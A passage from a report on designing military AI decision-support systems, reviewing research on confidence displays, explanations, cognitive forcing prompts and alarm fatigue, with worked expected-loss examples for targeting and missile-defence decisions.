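Without the notice, raising the displayed confidence from 60% to 80% raised adoption from 40% to 70%, although the advice was no better. A supplier could inflate displayed confidence to make a mediocre product more popular, and Li and colleagues warn about such manipulation. If the groups all started near 65% accuracy, participants reached about 77% when the average confidence was accurate and 72% when it was too high or too low. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 70%.

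Without help, only 12 of the 42 participants with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one described the problem correctly. With the notice and feedback, 32 and 31 did.

Recognising the problem did not produce better decisions. For the overconfident AI, the paper's rate of misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but its rate of disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the small improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. For the underconfident AI, none of these measures changed significantly. (The levels are hard to interpret. People who rejected 73% of correct advice and followed 41% of wrong advice could not have adopted 70% of all advice, so the rates must have different denominators.)

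Participants who learned that the AI was overconfident also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people treat overconfidence in a machine much as they treat arrogance in a colleague. A simpler possible explanation is that the notice exaggerated the AI's overconfidence. Its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the displayed 80% would get 60%, below the 65% that people managed alone. Subtracting the correct 10 points gives 70%, which is above it. This cannot explain why the notice failed to help with the underconfident AI, since the same exaggeration should have made people trust that AI more.

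A vague label such as "overconfident" leaves users to guess the size of the correction. Li and colleagues prefer to correct the scores, and an army that knows its scores run ten points high should do that rather than leave soldiers to subtract the difference. The experiments can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the feedback, and Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments. Their definition of calibration is also looser than the usual one, because it requires only that average confidence match average accuracy.

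### How explanations inform and how they persuade

A confidence score tells an officer how much to doubt an output, but not what to check. Explanations can help with that. Cancro and colleagues list several types, which would look like this for a system that flags missile launchers:

- It could highlight the part of the image that led to the flag. An officer who sees that the software has highlighted a shadow can reject it.
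- It could show the most similar training image, which might reveal that the closest match came from a different kind of terrain.
- It could say what would have changed the answer, for instance that a slightly shorter vehicle would have been labelled a fuel truck.

In the Minab case, a list of the dates of the source material might have prompted a reviewer to look for a newer image.

An explanation helps to identify errors only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. The odds that an output is right change as follows:

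odds after = odds before × (share of right outputs with such an explanation / share of wrong outputs with one).

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and gives a fluent written rationale with 95% of its right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones. Reading such a rationale should raise an officer's estimate that the output is right only from 90% to 90.5%. If the officer comes away 98% sure, the rationale has created over-trust.

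Now suppose the highlighted area falls on the vehicle in 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. A highlight on the vehicle should raise the officer's estimate that the output is right to about 98%, and a highlight elsewhere should lower it to 53%. The explanation is useful, but only to an officer who has time to look at the image.

Experiments with explanations have produced mixed results. Cancro and colleagues quote a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing confidence affected participants' trust but explanations did not seem to. Chen and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting in their abstract that text explanations improved decisions but in their results section crediting visual explanations and then listing them among the aids that had no significant effect. In the Israeli experiment described earlier, explanatory features reduced aversion to AI recommendations.

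### Letting professionals choose the explanation

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), the National Intelligence University study mentioned earlier, tested explanations on American intelligence staff. In one experiment, 75 imagery analysts began counting four-door sedans in blurry satellite images, and 47 finished. Some saw a single count from an AI. Others saw counts from six algorithms, with statistics showing how well each fitted the data and instructions for choosing the best.

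Analysts with the fuller version made fewer errors, 3.9 on average against 6.1, but not because they followed the AI more closely. Hood had generated the AI's counts at random around the right answer, so he could measure reliance by how close each analyst stayed to them. He found no significant difference in reliance between the groups.

It is not obvious how a table of statistics would help anyone recognise a sedan, but the disagreement between the algorithms may have helped. In the sample display, their counts ranged from 4 to 26, which shows that the image is hard to read. The shorter version gave only the figure 4. An analyst who saw the range had more reason to count again.

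In another experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors counted mistakes in written passages. Hood let half of them choose between the short and full versions, and 68% of that half chose the short one. Choice had no significant effect on accuracy overall, but it raised the accuracy of people with the short version to that of people assigned the full one. Since nobody relied more on the AI, Hood thinks people who had a choice worked harder.

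Choice had a clearer effect on whether people finished the task. Of the 62 people in each group, 55 finished when they could choose and 28 when they could not. This difference makes the accuracy results less reliable, because the 28 who stayed were probably unusually patient or motivated.

In both experiments, participants with the short version reported relying on the AI more, but their actual reliance did not differ significantly. The difference in reported reliance was borderline among the imagery analysts. The monograph's opening summary says the reverse, that people reported relying more on advice that came with more explanation, but its detailed results contradict this. The monograph also prints the same pair of averages for errors and for reported reliance in the editing experiment, so one pair is probably a copying mistake. The finding that choice kept people working is more secure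 than any claim about how explanations changed their trust.

### Numbers, words and symbols

*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion piece in War on the Rocks, imagines a soldier whose small drone reports three men a kilometre away and gives a 59% chance that they are hostile. It argues that one soldier will treat this figure as a coin toss and another as a near certainty. The piece reports no experiment, but its example shows how much the format of a confidence display could matter.

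| Format | The same output | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 59% likely hostile | Soldiers may read it differently |
| Band | Medium (50–75%) | Treats 51% and 74% alike |
| Words | Probably hostile | "Probably" has no fixed value |
| Fading symbol | A partly dimmed icon | Hard to read an exact value |
| Alternatives | Hostile patrol 59%, police 30%, farmers 11% | Takes longer to read |

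By the rule for weighing errors, 59% confidence justifies a strike only if a wrong strike is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a missed target. It could easily justify sending the drone for a closer look. A number lets the soldier compare the same output with the thresholds for investigating and for firing, but the soldier has to do this under stress. Bands would be quicker to use if their boundaries matched those thresholds. Setting the boundaries requires deciding in advance how bad a wrong strike is, and a commander should decide that, not the software's designer.

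Hood compared numbers with words in two experiments with online participants, 103 in one and 157 in the other, who decided whether to produce imaginary films. It generally made little difference whether the AI gave a "75-percent probability" of success or called success "likely". But when the format changed between practice and the real task, people whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more of the AI's recommendations, while those led to feel expert did not. This could be a problem in operations centres, where Hood notes that staff often switch computers between shifts.

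Bryant describes a further experiment on the combat identification aid. It compared an icon that dimmed as reliability fell with a continuous bar, and compared building the reliability information into the identification signal with showing it separately. The dimming icon helped participants tell enemies from friends, and building reliability into the signal led to more appropriate reliance.

These results do not show which format works best when time is short. Chen and colleagues estimated the amount of information a user must process at 0.6 for confidence levels, 1.5 for text explanations and 1.7 for visual ones. That suggests a number is quicker to use than an explanation, but the figures come from a formula, not from timing people. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from a confidence display that changed while they flew an approach, so a busy person can use at least some confidence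 information.

There is also little evidence from military users. The Israeli participants were military personnel. Hood's professionals included staff of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Defense Department, but his tasks were counting cars and written mistakes. Bryant does not say that the people who tested the combat identification aid were soldiers, although he says the participants in another experiment from the same project were Canadian reservists.

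## How can a system prompt its user to question it?

Confidence scores and explanations help only users who read them, and an officer in a hurry can approve a target without doing so. A questioning prompt is any feature that makes the user examine a recommendation before accepting it. Some have precedents in medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such features cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

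The designs differ mainly in what appears on the screen and when.

| Design | What happens on screen |
|---|---|
| Commit first | The user sees the raw evidence and records a judgement. The system then shows its advice, and the user keeps or changes the judgement. |
| Delay | The user sees the evidence and a waiting message. The advice appears after a fixed time, such as 30 seconds. |
| On request | The user sees the evidence and a button. The advice appears only if the user clicks the button. |
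| Counter-evidence | The system shows its advice with the strongest evidence against it. The user weighs both and decides. |
| Question | The system shows its advice and asks about the grounds for accepting it. The user answers, then decides. |
| Unranked options | The system shows several courses of action with their pros and cons. The user picks one or writes another. |
| Adaptive warning | The system shows its advice and tracks the user's choices. A warning appears only when those choices suggest over-reliance. |

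### One target, two designs

Suppose a drone photographs a long vehicle under a net beside a barn. The software labels it a missile launcher and recommends a strike, but it is a grain truck. With the commit-first design, the officer would go through these steps:

1. The screen shows the photograph, a map and the times of the sensor readings, but no label.
2. The officer has to choose between "launcher", "other military vehicle", "civilian vehicle" and "cannot tell", and picks "civilian vehicle".
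3. The software's label, "launcher", appears beside the officer's answer.
4. The officer keeps the answer, changes it or sends the drone back for another look.

With the counter-evidence design, the same recommendation would look like this:

1. The screen shows the photograph, the label "launcher" and the recommendation to strike.
2. Two further items appear below. The vehicle has stood in the same place for nine days, although launchers in the area usually move every night, and a photograph from the previous afternoon shows people loading sacks.
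3. The officer marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with a launcher.
4. The officer accepts the recommendation, rejects it or sends the drone back.

The commit-first design depends on how well the officer can interpret the image. An officer who cannot tell a launcher from a truck under a net can only guess, and may sensibly abandon that guess when the software's label differs. The counter-evidence design is limited by what the system can search. A search of the target database, for instance, would have missed the 2019 note about the Minab school. Because this design shows the label first, the officer may also explain away the contrary evidence, such as by deciding that the sacks are camouflage.

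### What an independent judgement adds

In the earlier example, 90 of the software's 100 recommendations are right. Suppose an officer judges each target before seeing the advice, and agrees with 80% of the right recommendations and disagrees with 80% of the wrong ones. The officer and the software then agree on 74 targets, and the software is right on 72 of them (97%). They disagree on the other 26, and the software is right on 18 of those (69%). Comparing the advice with the officer's own judgement therefore sorts the recommendations into a more reliable and a less reliable group, much as a confidence score would.

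If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the officer should approve only the 74 strikes on which the officer and the software agree. That results in two wrong strikes and 18 missed targets, which together are as bad as 58 missed targets, compared with 90 for rejecting everything. If the two errors were equally bad, the officer should follow the software even where they disagree, so the officer's first judgement would not affect the decision.

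The gain depends on the officer and the software making different mistakes. If the same decoys fool both, and the officer catches only three of the software's ten errors, they agree on 79 targets and only 91% of those recommendations are right. That is below the 95% threshold, so the officer should again reject everything.

Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of automation bias favours designs that make users engage actively and verify the output independently. Independence matters because an officer who checks a recommendation against the database that produced it will often repeat any error in it, as will a second algorithm trained on the same images.

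*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes a small flight-simulator experiment from 1992, which suggests that gathering the evidence oneself offers some protection against bad advice. An automated checklist suggested that pilots shut down one engine when the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist. Crews with the automated version also discussed less information before acting.

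Most prompts cannot prevent errors of omission, because the prompts appear only when the system recommends something. French and Lindsay cite another simulator study in which people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems the aid did not announce, while people without the aid noticed 97%. An officer could judge every scene before seeing whether the software had flagged anything, but would then do most of the work the software was supposed to save.

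### The main experiment on cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of the designs on 199 American crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

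Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. The rest used a forcing design, in which they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to get it. Each participant answered two sets of 12 scored questions, with a different design for each set, and the AI was wrong on three questions in each set.

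| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Complexity of the system, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But it undid a little less than half of the harm from the wrong advice, so people still did better on those questions with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which is best.

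Forcing made no significant difference across all the questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. Forcing seems to have made people slightly worse at following good advice, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

Suppose these changes carried over to a targeting system that is right 90% of the time. For every 100 recommendations, officers would follow 1.6 fewer wrong ones and reject 4.5 more right ones. The prompt would be worthwhile only if a wrong strike were at least 2.8 times as bad as a missed target. Many commanders would accept that ratio, but it rises with the system's accuracy, reaching about 15 at 98%. Soldiers may also respond quite differently from crowdworkers choosing ingredients.

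### Did users dislike what helped them?

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but its detailed results support a weaker claim. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but not as more difficult to work with. Their trust and their wish to use the system frequently were slightly lower with forcing, but not significantly.

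Most of the support comes from correlations. Participants who trusted or liked their system more did worse when its advice was wrong. An irritating design may have made people think harder, or people who trust a system may be more likely to follow its mistakes. Under either explanation, an army that chose the design its soldiers said they liked could pick the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

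Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing prompts raised the share of people high in this trait who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, the share rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The prompts therefore helped people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, but mostly with the easier task.

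### Later results are mixed

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, possibly because nobody can check a prediction of violence by studying the file more closely, so forcing people to think may not reveal the error. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. If the same is true of prompts, they should work better for identifying a vehicle in a clear photograph than for predicting an enemy's next move.

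Language models add another difficulty because users can combine their own answer with the model's instead of choosing one. Ashktorab and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing on 34 people who wrote replies to customer-support questions using a language model and a reference document. Forcing improved the text overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the model's fabrications. Some participants added the model's reply to their own correct answer even when the two conflicted. An analyst who did this could file a summary containing both an accurate reading of a ship's manifest and a false one.

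The experiment also suggests that prompts could have a delayed drawback. Participants who had used a forcing feature called Formulate took more of the model's text when the feature was absent. Ashktorab and colleagues think these participants were probably compensating for their earlier effort. The result is tentative, with only 34 participants, but it is a reason to measure what users do after a prompt is removed as well as while it is present.

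Crowdworkers may also need prompting more than professionals do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, the rate of automation bias was about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often it occurred but seemed to make it more severe. Experts would make fewer errors for a prompt to prevent, though the prompt could still slow them down and make them reject some good advice.

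### Showing the case against a recommendation

Veluwenkamp and Buijsman call evidence against a system's output a "defeater" and propose building such evidence into decision-support systems. An undercutting defeater gives the user a reason to doubt the basis of the advice, such as the age of a photograph. A rebutting defeater supports a different answer, as the picture of people loading sacks does. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. Targeting may be an exception, because a warning about stale data, as in the Minab case, can be useful even if nothing suggests what the target really is.

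As with explanations, contrary evidence helps only if it differs between right and wrong recommendations. Suppose 90 out of 100 recommendations are right, and the system finds strong contrary evidence for 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Fifteen recommendations would then carry such evidence, and nine of those would still be right. The other 85 would be right about 95% of the time. An officer should therefore re-examine the 15 before rejecting them. If the system always displayed an objection, even a weak one, it would be harder to tell which recommendations to re-examine.

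Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which the user never consults easily available contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the user sees the evidence but follows the machine anyway. Having the system display the evidence is an obvious remedy for the weak form. They propose it mainly for the strong form, where it is less certain to help because these users have already seen the evidence. It might still work if users take an objection more seriously when it comes from the machine they trust.

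*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) cites a related proposal to reduce excessive trust by showing users examples of a system's failures, its performance history and its limitations. For the truck, the screen might show the last three farm vehicles that the software mistook for launchers, which would give the officer something specific to check in the photograph.

Some later work overstates the evidence for this approach. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on AI when they must consider why its suggestion might be wrong. None of their three designs asked participants to do that.

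### Asking about the grounds for accepting

Cornelissen, Haselager and colleagues have developed the idea of a "reflection machine", which questions the user about a recommendation. In the medical version that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, it asks the user why the system gave its advice, whether another interpretation is possible and what context the system may have overlooked. It can also point out inconsistent data or an unusual patient. For the vehicle beside the barn, it might ask, "What would you expect to see here if this were a farm truck?" The officer would have to answer before approving the strike.

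The questions come from software, so they could also be faulty. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine poses less risk than an ordinary adviser because it does not present facts for the user to accept. This is only partly convincing, because a machine that asks five questions about the vehicle's shape and none about the date of the photograph directs the officer's attention to the shape. If the problem is the date, five thoughtful answers could leave the officer more confident in a bad recommendation.

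The answers could also become a formality, with officers typing "matches known launcher" every time. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user wrote. Language models make such questions easier to generate, but the user and the model could adapt to each other until the exchange becomes superficial.

Reflection takes time, so Jovchevski and colleagues do not recommend it for decisions made within seconds. They would place reflection machines at selected points in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, but not as an extra layer of authorisation. An officer could answer questions when adding a building to a target list days ahead, but not when deciding whether to fire at a possible incoming missile, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

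Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case for these tools but do not test them. French and Lindsay argue indirectly from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants were less likely to obey a harmful authority when a rebellious peer or a second authority was present. They think software could have a similar effect by prompting users with the question "Are you sure we should be doing this?" However, Milgram's dissenters were people, and some participants in the field study of military ethics described earlier rejected a robot's moral advice because it came from a machine.

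### Warning only when reliance looks excessive

Showing a prompt with every recommendation takes time, and the prompts may lose their effect through repetition, so some researchers have tried to show them only when users need them. Okamura and Yamada studied this in 2020 with people who chose whether to do a task themselves or give it to a machine. Their system counted how often a person had made the wrong choice, and signaled when the pattern suggested that the person was relying on the machine too much or too little.

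According to Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Okamura and Yamada's participants kept over-relying on the machine even though a reliability indicator was constantly visible. An additional signal fixed the problem. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did benefit from a constant display, but a well-timed signal can evidently help some users whom a constant display does not. An army would find it hard to copy the method directly, because counting a user's wrong choices requires knowing which choices were wrong.

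Fukuchi and Yamada tried to predict reliance instead of waiting for mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the software will succeed at a task. Their model estimates the probability that the user will hand over the task if a cue appears (*r*₁) and if it does not (*r*₀). The system shows the cue when this would bring the user's reliance sufficiently closer to *p*:

|*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*| > *t*.

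A higher value of *t* means fewer cues. (The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its explanation and examples fit this version.) In one case, *p* was 85%, and the model predicted that the user would rely on the software 66% of the time with a cue and 35% without. The cue would reduce the gap from about 50 percentage points to about 20, so the system showed it, and the user correctly handed over the task.

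The researchers tested selected cues on 52 crowdworkers, who read distorted characters in 60 images with help from software that was right about half the time. Each cue showed the software's confidence in its answer. The researchers compared this group with 151 people from an earlier round who had received cues at random. People given random cues were worse at choosing between their own answer and the software's when they received fewer cues, but the number made little difference to people given selected cues. This is promising, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

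The method sometimes mispredicted how people would behave. One participant watched the software fail three times in a row and stopped using it, even for an image that it would have read correctly. The system gave no cue because it predicted that this person would rely on the software about 96% of the time with or without one. It seems to have overestimated how much people would rely on the software for that type of image and given too little weight to the failures this person had just seen.

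The formula is also meant to match people's reliance to the software's accuracy, which is usually a mistake, as the earlier example of 100 recommendations shows. Someone who would be right 84% of the time alone should never hand over a task to software that is right 70% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method does not account for the user's ability.

A military version would also depend on the quality of the software's confidence scores. If the system uses an inflated score as *p*, an officer who relies on the software will appear well calibrated and get no warning.

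### Offering options instead of a recommendation

French and Lindsay argue that AI should give military commanders several options, never just one. In their view, a single option makes the software an authority. With several options and their pros and cons, the commander still has to think through the choice and is clearly responsible for it. They also hope to preserve skills that people lose when machines decide for them. They point out that the US Navy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly so that they could recognise a fault in GPS.

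French and Lindsay also base their case on stress, since people under fire may notice too little or believe that they have only two choices. Their example is Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb killed one of their own. An analysis they cite found that the Marines missed visual cues, such as a car riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. Software might have reported that the car was not carrying a heavy load, or reminded the Marines of the rules on opening fire, without telling them what to do.

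The main objection to showing several options is that the system still chooses which ones appear. A planning tool might consider 40 plans and show three. If all three are ways of striking the same building, the commander can choose the weapon, but nothing prompts them to ask whether the building is a valid target. In the Minab case, seeing several options for destroying a supposed naval facility would not have given anyone a reason to doubt that it was a naval facility.

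Leaving the list unranked doesn't solve this. A designer can still make one option attractive by describing its advantages more fully or placing it beside two poor alternatives. French and Lindsay acknowledge that programmers would have to decide how to balance strategic, operational and tactical objectives. That decision would shape the list before a commander saw it.

To reduce the problem, the list could always include waiting and gathering more information, and the tool could show which plans it discarded and why. Staff could also write down their own options before seeing the software's, which would combine this design with committing first. All of this takes time, and developing a single course of action is the fastest way to plan when time is very short, according to a US Army handbook. Option generators therefore seem better suited to planning a campaign than to deciding whether to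 fire at an approaching aircraft.

### Which designs have military users tried?

There appears to be no published experiment showing that delayed advice, advice on request, counter-evidence, reflective questions or adaptive warnings improve the decisions of military users. The support for these designs comes from studies of civilians or from argument.

Hood's car-counting experiment with imagery analysts comes closest to testing unranked options. The analysts who saw several counts had a lower error rate, but they also got statistics and instructions, so the options may not have caused the difference. Counting cars is also a much narrower problem than choosing a military plan.

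West Point cadets used the commit-first design in a study by Kahn and colleagues, identifying each aircraft before seeing any advice. The experiment was about something else, and every cadet committed first, so the results cannot show whether doing so helped. If it did, it partly explains the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice, and they might make more errors with a targeting system that shows its recommendation from the start.

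## How often should a system prompt questioning?

A questioning prompt takes time even when the advice is right, so designers have to decide when it should appear. A designer who wants the system to err towards doubt has two options. One is to understate its confidence, for instance by showing 70% on recommendations that are right 90% of the time. An officer who believes that figure under-trusts the system by 20 percentage points. The other is to show the accurate 90% and ask for a check anyway, because a wrong strike would do so much harm. The check adds a task, but an officer who believes the 90% figure has calibrated trust.

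### Why understating confidence is a poor safeguard

An AI that understates its confidence makes people more careful only until they learn to correct for it. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, and their only useful clue was the confidence it reported. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly. Among those with an underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten. They had learned that this AI was usually right when it reported 50% confidence.

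Those conditions were unusually good for learning. Feedback was immediate, and the scores separated right from wrong answers so clearly that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. In the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, people who saw understated scores and got no feedback had a disuse rate of 83%, compared with 73% for those who saw accurate scores. A second group, which got feedback and a notice about the understatement, trusted the AI's answers less than the first (an average of 4.42 versus 4.99), although the answers were equally accurate.

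In a military unit, an experienced officer might therefore read 70% as 90% while a new arrival takes it literally, and the two would make different decisions from the same score. If engineers later corrected the scores, the experienced officer might keep adding 20 points and over-trust the system.

Understated scores may also change how sure users are of their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the confidence an AI displays. Among people who had been surer than the AI, this improved calibration for the overconfident but worsened it for the underconfident. An understated display could thus make a hesitant but competent analyst more hesitant.

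The best argument for understating a system's confidence is that overstating it does more damage. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that confident wrong answers hurt people's later performance with an AI more than unconfident right answers did. This gives engineers a reason to avoid overstating confidence when they are unsure of the true figure, but it does not justify lowering a figure they know to be accurate.

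### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the system shows honest confidence scores and the user would accept the advice if nothing prompted a check. Let

- *p* be the probability that the advice is right,
- *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice,
- *d* the probability that a check catches wrong advice,
- *f* the probability that a check leads the user to reject right advice,
- *B* the loss from that rejection, and
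- *c* the cost of the delay.

Accepting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Checking first has an expected loss of

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *pfB* + *c*.

The system should prompt a check when this is the smaller loss, which means when

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *pfB* + *c*.

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

*p* < (*dL* − *c*) / (*dL* + *fB*).

The table shows three cases with *L* = 100, *f* = 0.05 and *B* = 20. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real system.

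| Case | *d* | *c* | Prompt if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, careful check | 0.4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Slow, careful check | 0.4 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Quick, careless check | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 |

When a check is quick and careful, the rule calls for a prompt on any recommendation that is less than 95% likely to be right, so a system that is right 90% of the time still needs some prompts. If the harm from the delay is at least as great as the harm the check prevents when the advice is wrong (*c* ≥ *dL*), the system should never prompt.

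The rule compares checking with accepting, but users can also reject advice, which has an expected loss of *pB*. In the first case, rejecting is best when *p* is below about 0.77, checking is best between 0.77 and 0.95, and accepting is best above that. In the other two cases, checking is never the best option, so the user should accept advice when *p* is above 0.83 and reject it when *p* is lower. A slow or careless check helps only people who would otherwise accept advice they should reject.

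Applying the first case to the 100 recommendations used earlier (50 marked 98%, 30 marked 90% and 20 marked 70%) shows how much the choice of policy matters.

| Policy | Prompts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 1,000 |
| Prompt every time | 100 | 790 |
| Prompt on those marked 90% or 70% | 50 | 731 |
| Reject those marked 70%, accept the rest | 0 | 680 |
| Reject those marked 70%, prompt on those marked 90% | 30 | 617 |

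In this example, prompting on half the recommendations works better than prompting on all of them, because checking the most reliable ones does more harm than good. A user who acts sensibly on accurate scores does better than either, even without prompts. Most of the possible gain comes from the scores, and prompts add a smaller amount.

### Estimating what a check achieves

The hardest numbers to find are *d* and *f*. They should measure only the difference the prompt makes, since some users would have caught the error anyway. The cognitive forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests about 0.16 for *d* and 0.05 for *f*. Using these with the other values from the first case lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.88.

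Checks can also be much worse at separating good advice from bad than the illustration assumes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode 35–44% of its wrong advice and 23–32% of its right advice, depending on the interface. Richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. If a prompted check had rates like these, the threshold would be about 0.86. The change is modest because *B*, the penalty for rejecting good advice, is only 20 in this example. If *B* were 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.6.

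An army would need to measure *d* and *f* with its own users and tasks, perhaps by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. It would also need to check *p*, because if the scores are too high, the system will skip prompts where users need them.

### Planned strikes and missile defence

For a planned strike on a building, an hour's delay often does little harm because the building will still be there, but a mistake could kill many people. If *L* is 1,000 and the other values stay as in the first case, the threshold rises to 99.5%, so the system should prompt a check on almost every such target.

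Missile defence is very different. Suppose that shooting down a friendly jet and losing the battery to a missile each count as a loss of 100, and that a check counts as an average loss of 30 because the missile may arrive before the check is finished. The threshold is then only 22%. A crew with less than a minute may also catch few errors, and if *d* falls below 0.3, the system should not prompt at all.

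After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the board of inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, so delay alone would have been an effective check. Waiting is also dangerous only when the target really is a missile. A crew that rarely faces missiles and works among many friendly aircraft therefore has more reason to pause than one under heavy attack.

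### Most prompts will be unnecessary

When a wrong strike would be very harmful, the rule results in many prompts about advice that turns out to be correct. If the system prompts on the recommendations marked 90% or 70%, 41 of the 50 prompts are about correct advice. Users who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking for errors. This effect, called habituation, lowers *d*.

Alarm designers face the same problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, to miss as few dangers as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, and people may respond to them more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, studies have classified 80–99% of hospital alarms as false or clinically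 insignificant. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts about possible aircraft conflicts in West African airspace and judged 313 of them false.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, a small experiment with 30 care providers, suggests that adjusting monitors to the patient's condition helps. Providers with adjusted monitors got fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

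The evidence from aviation is less consistent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with alerts as false ones became more common. Their performance on the flying task improved at the same time, so ignoring the alerts had freed some attention for other work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 alerts at five facilities. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no less likely to do so.

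Controllers watch the traffic themselves, and in that study they often acted before the alert sounded. An officer reviewing a finished target recommendation has much less independent information, so the reassuring result may not apply. Driving studies also have mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that in some simulator experiments drivers complied less with warnings when false alarms were more frequent, while in others compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

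None of these studies tested prompts that ask a user to question a targeting recommendation. But if users became habituated to prompts on all 100 recommendations and *d* fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected loss would rise from 790 to 1,090. That exceeds the loss from accepting every recommendation, because the prompts would cause delays and users would still miss nine errors in ten.

### What users infer when no prompt appears

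In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separates two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a warning when it comes. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than earlier in this report. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world.

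When a system prompts questioning only selectively, officers may ignore a prompt they have seen too often, and they may also treat a recommendation without a prompt as safe. In the example, one of the 50 recommendations marked 98% is wrong, and an officer who used to glance at all of them might now be less likely to catch it. The danger is greatest when the system assigns high confidence for a bad reason, as with a decoy unlike anything in its training data.

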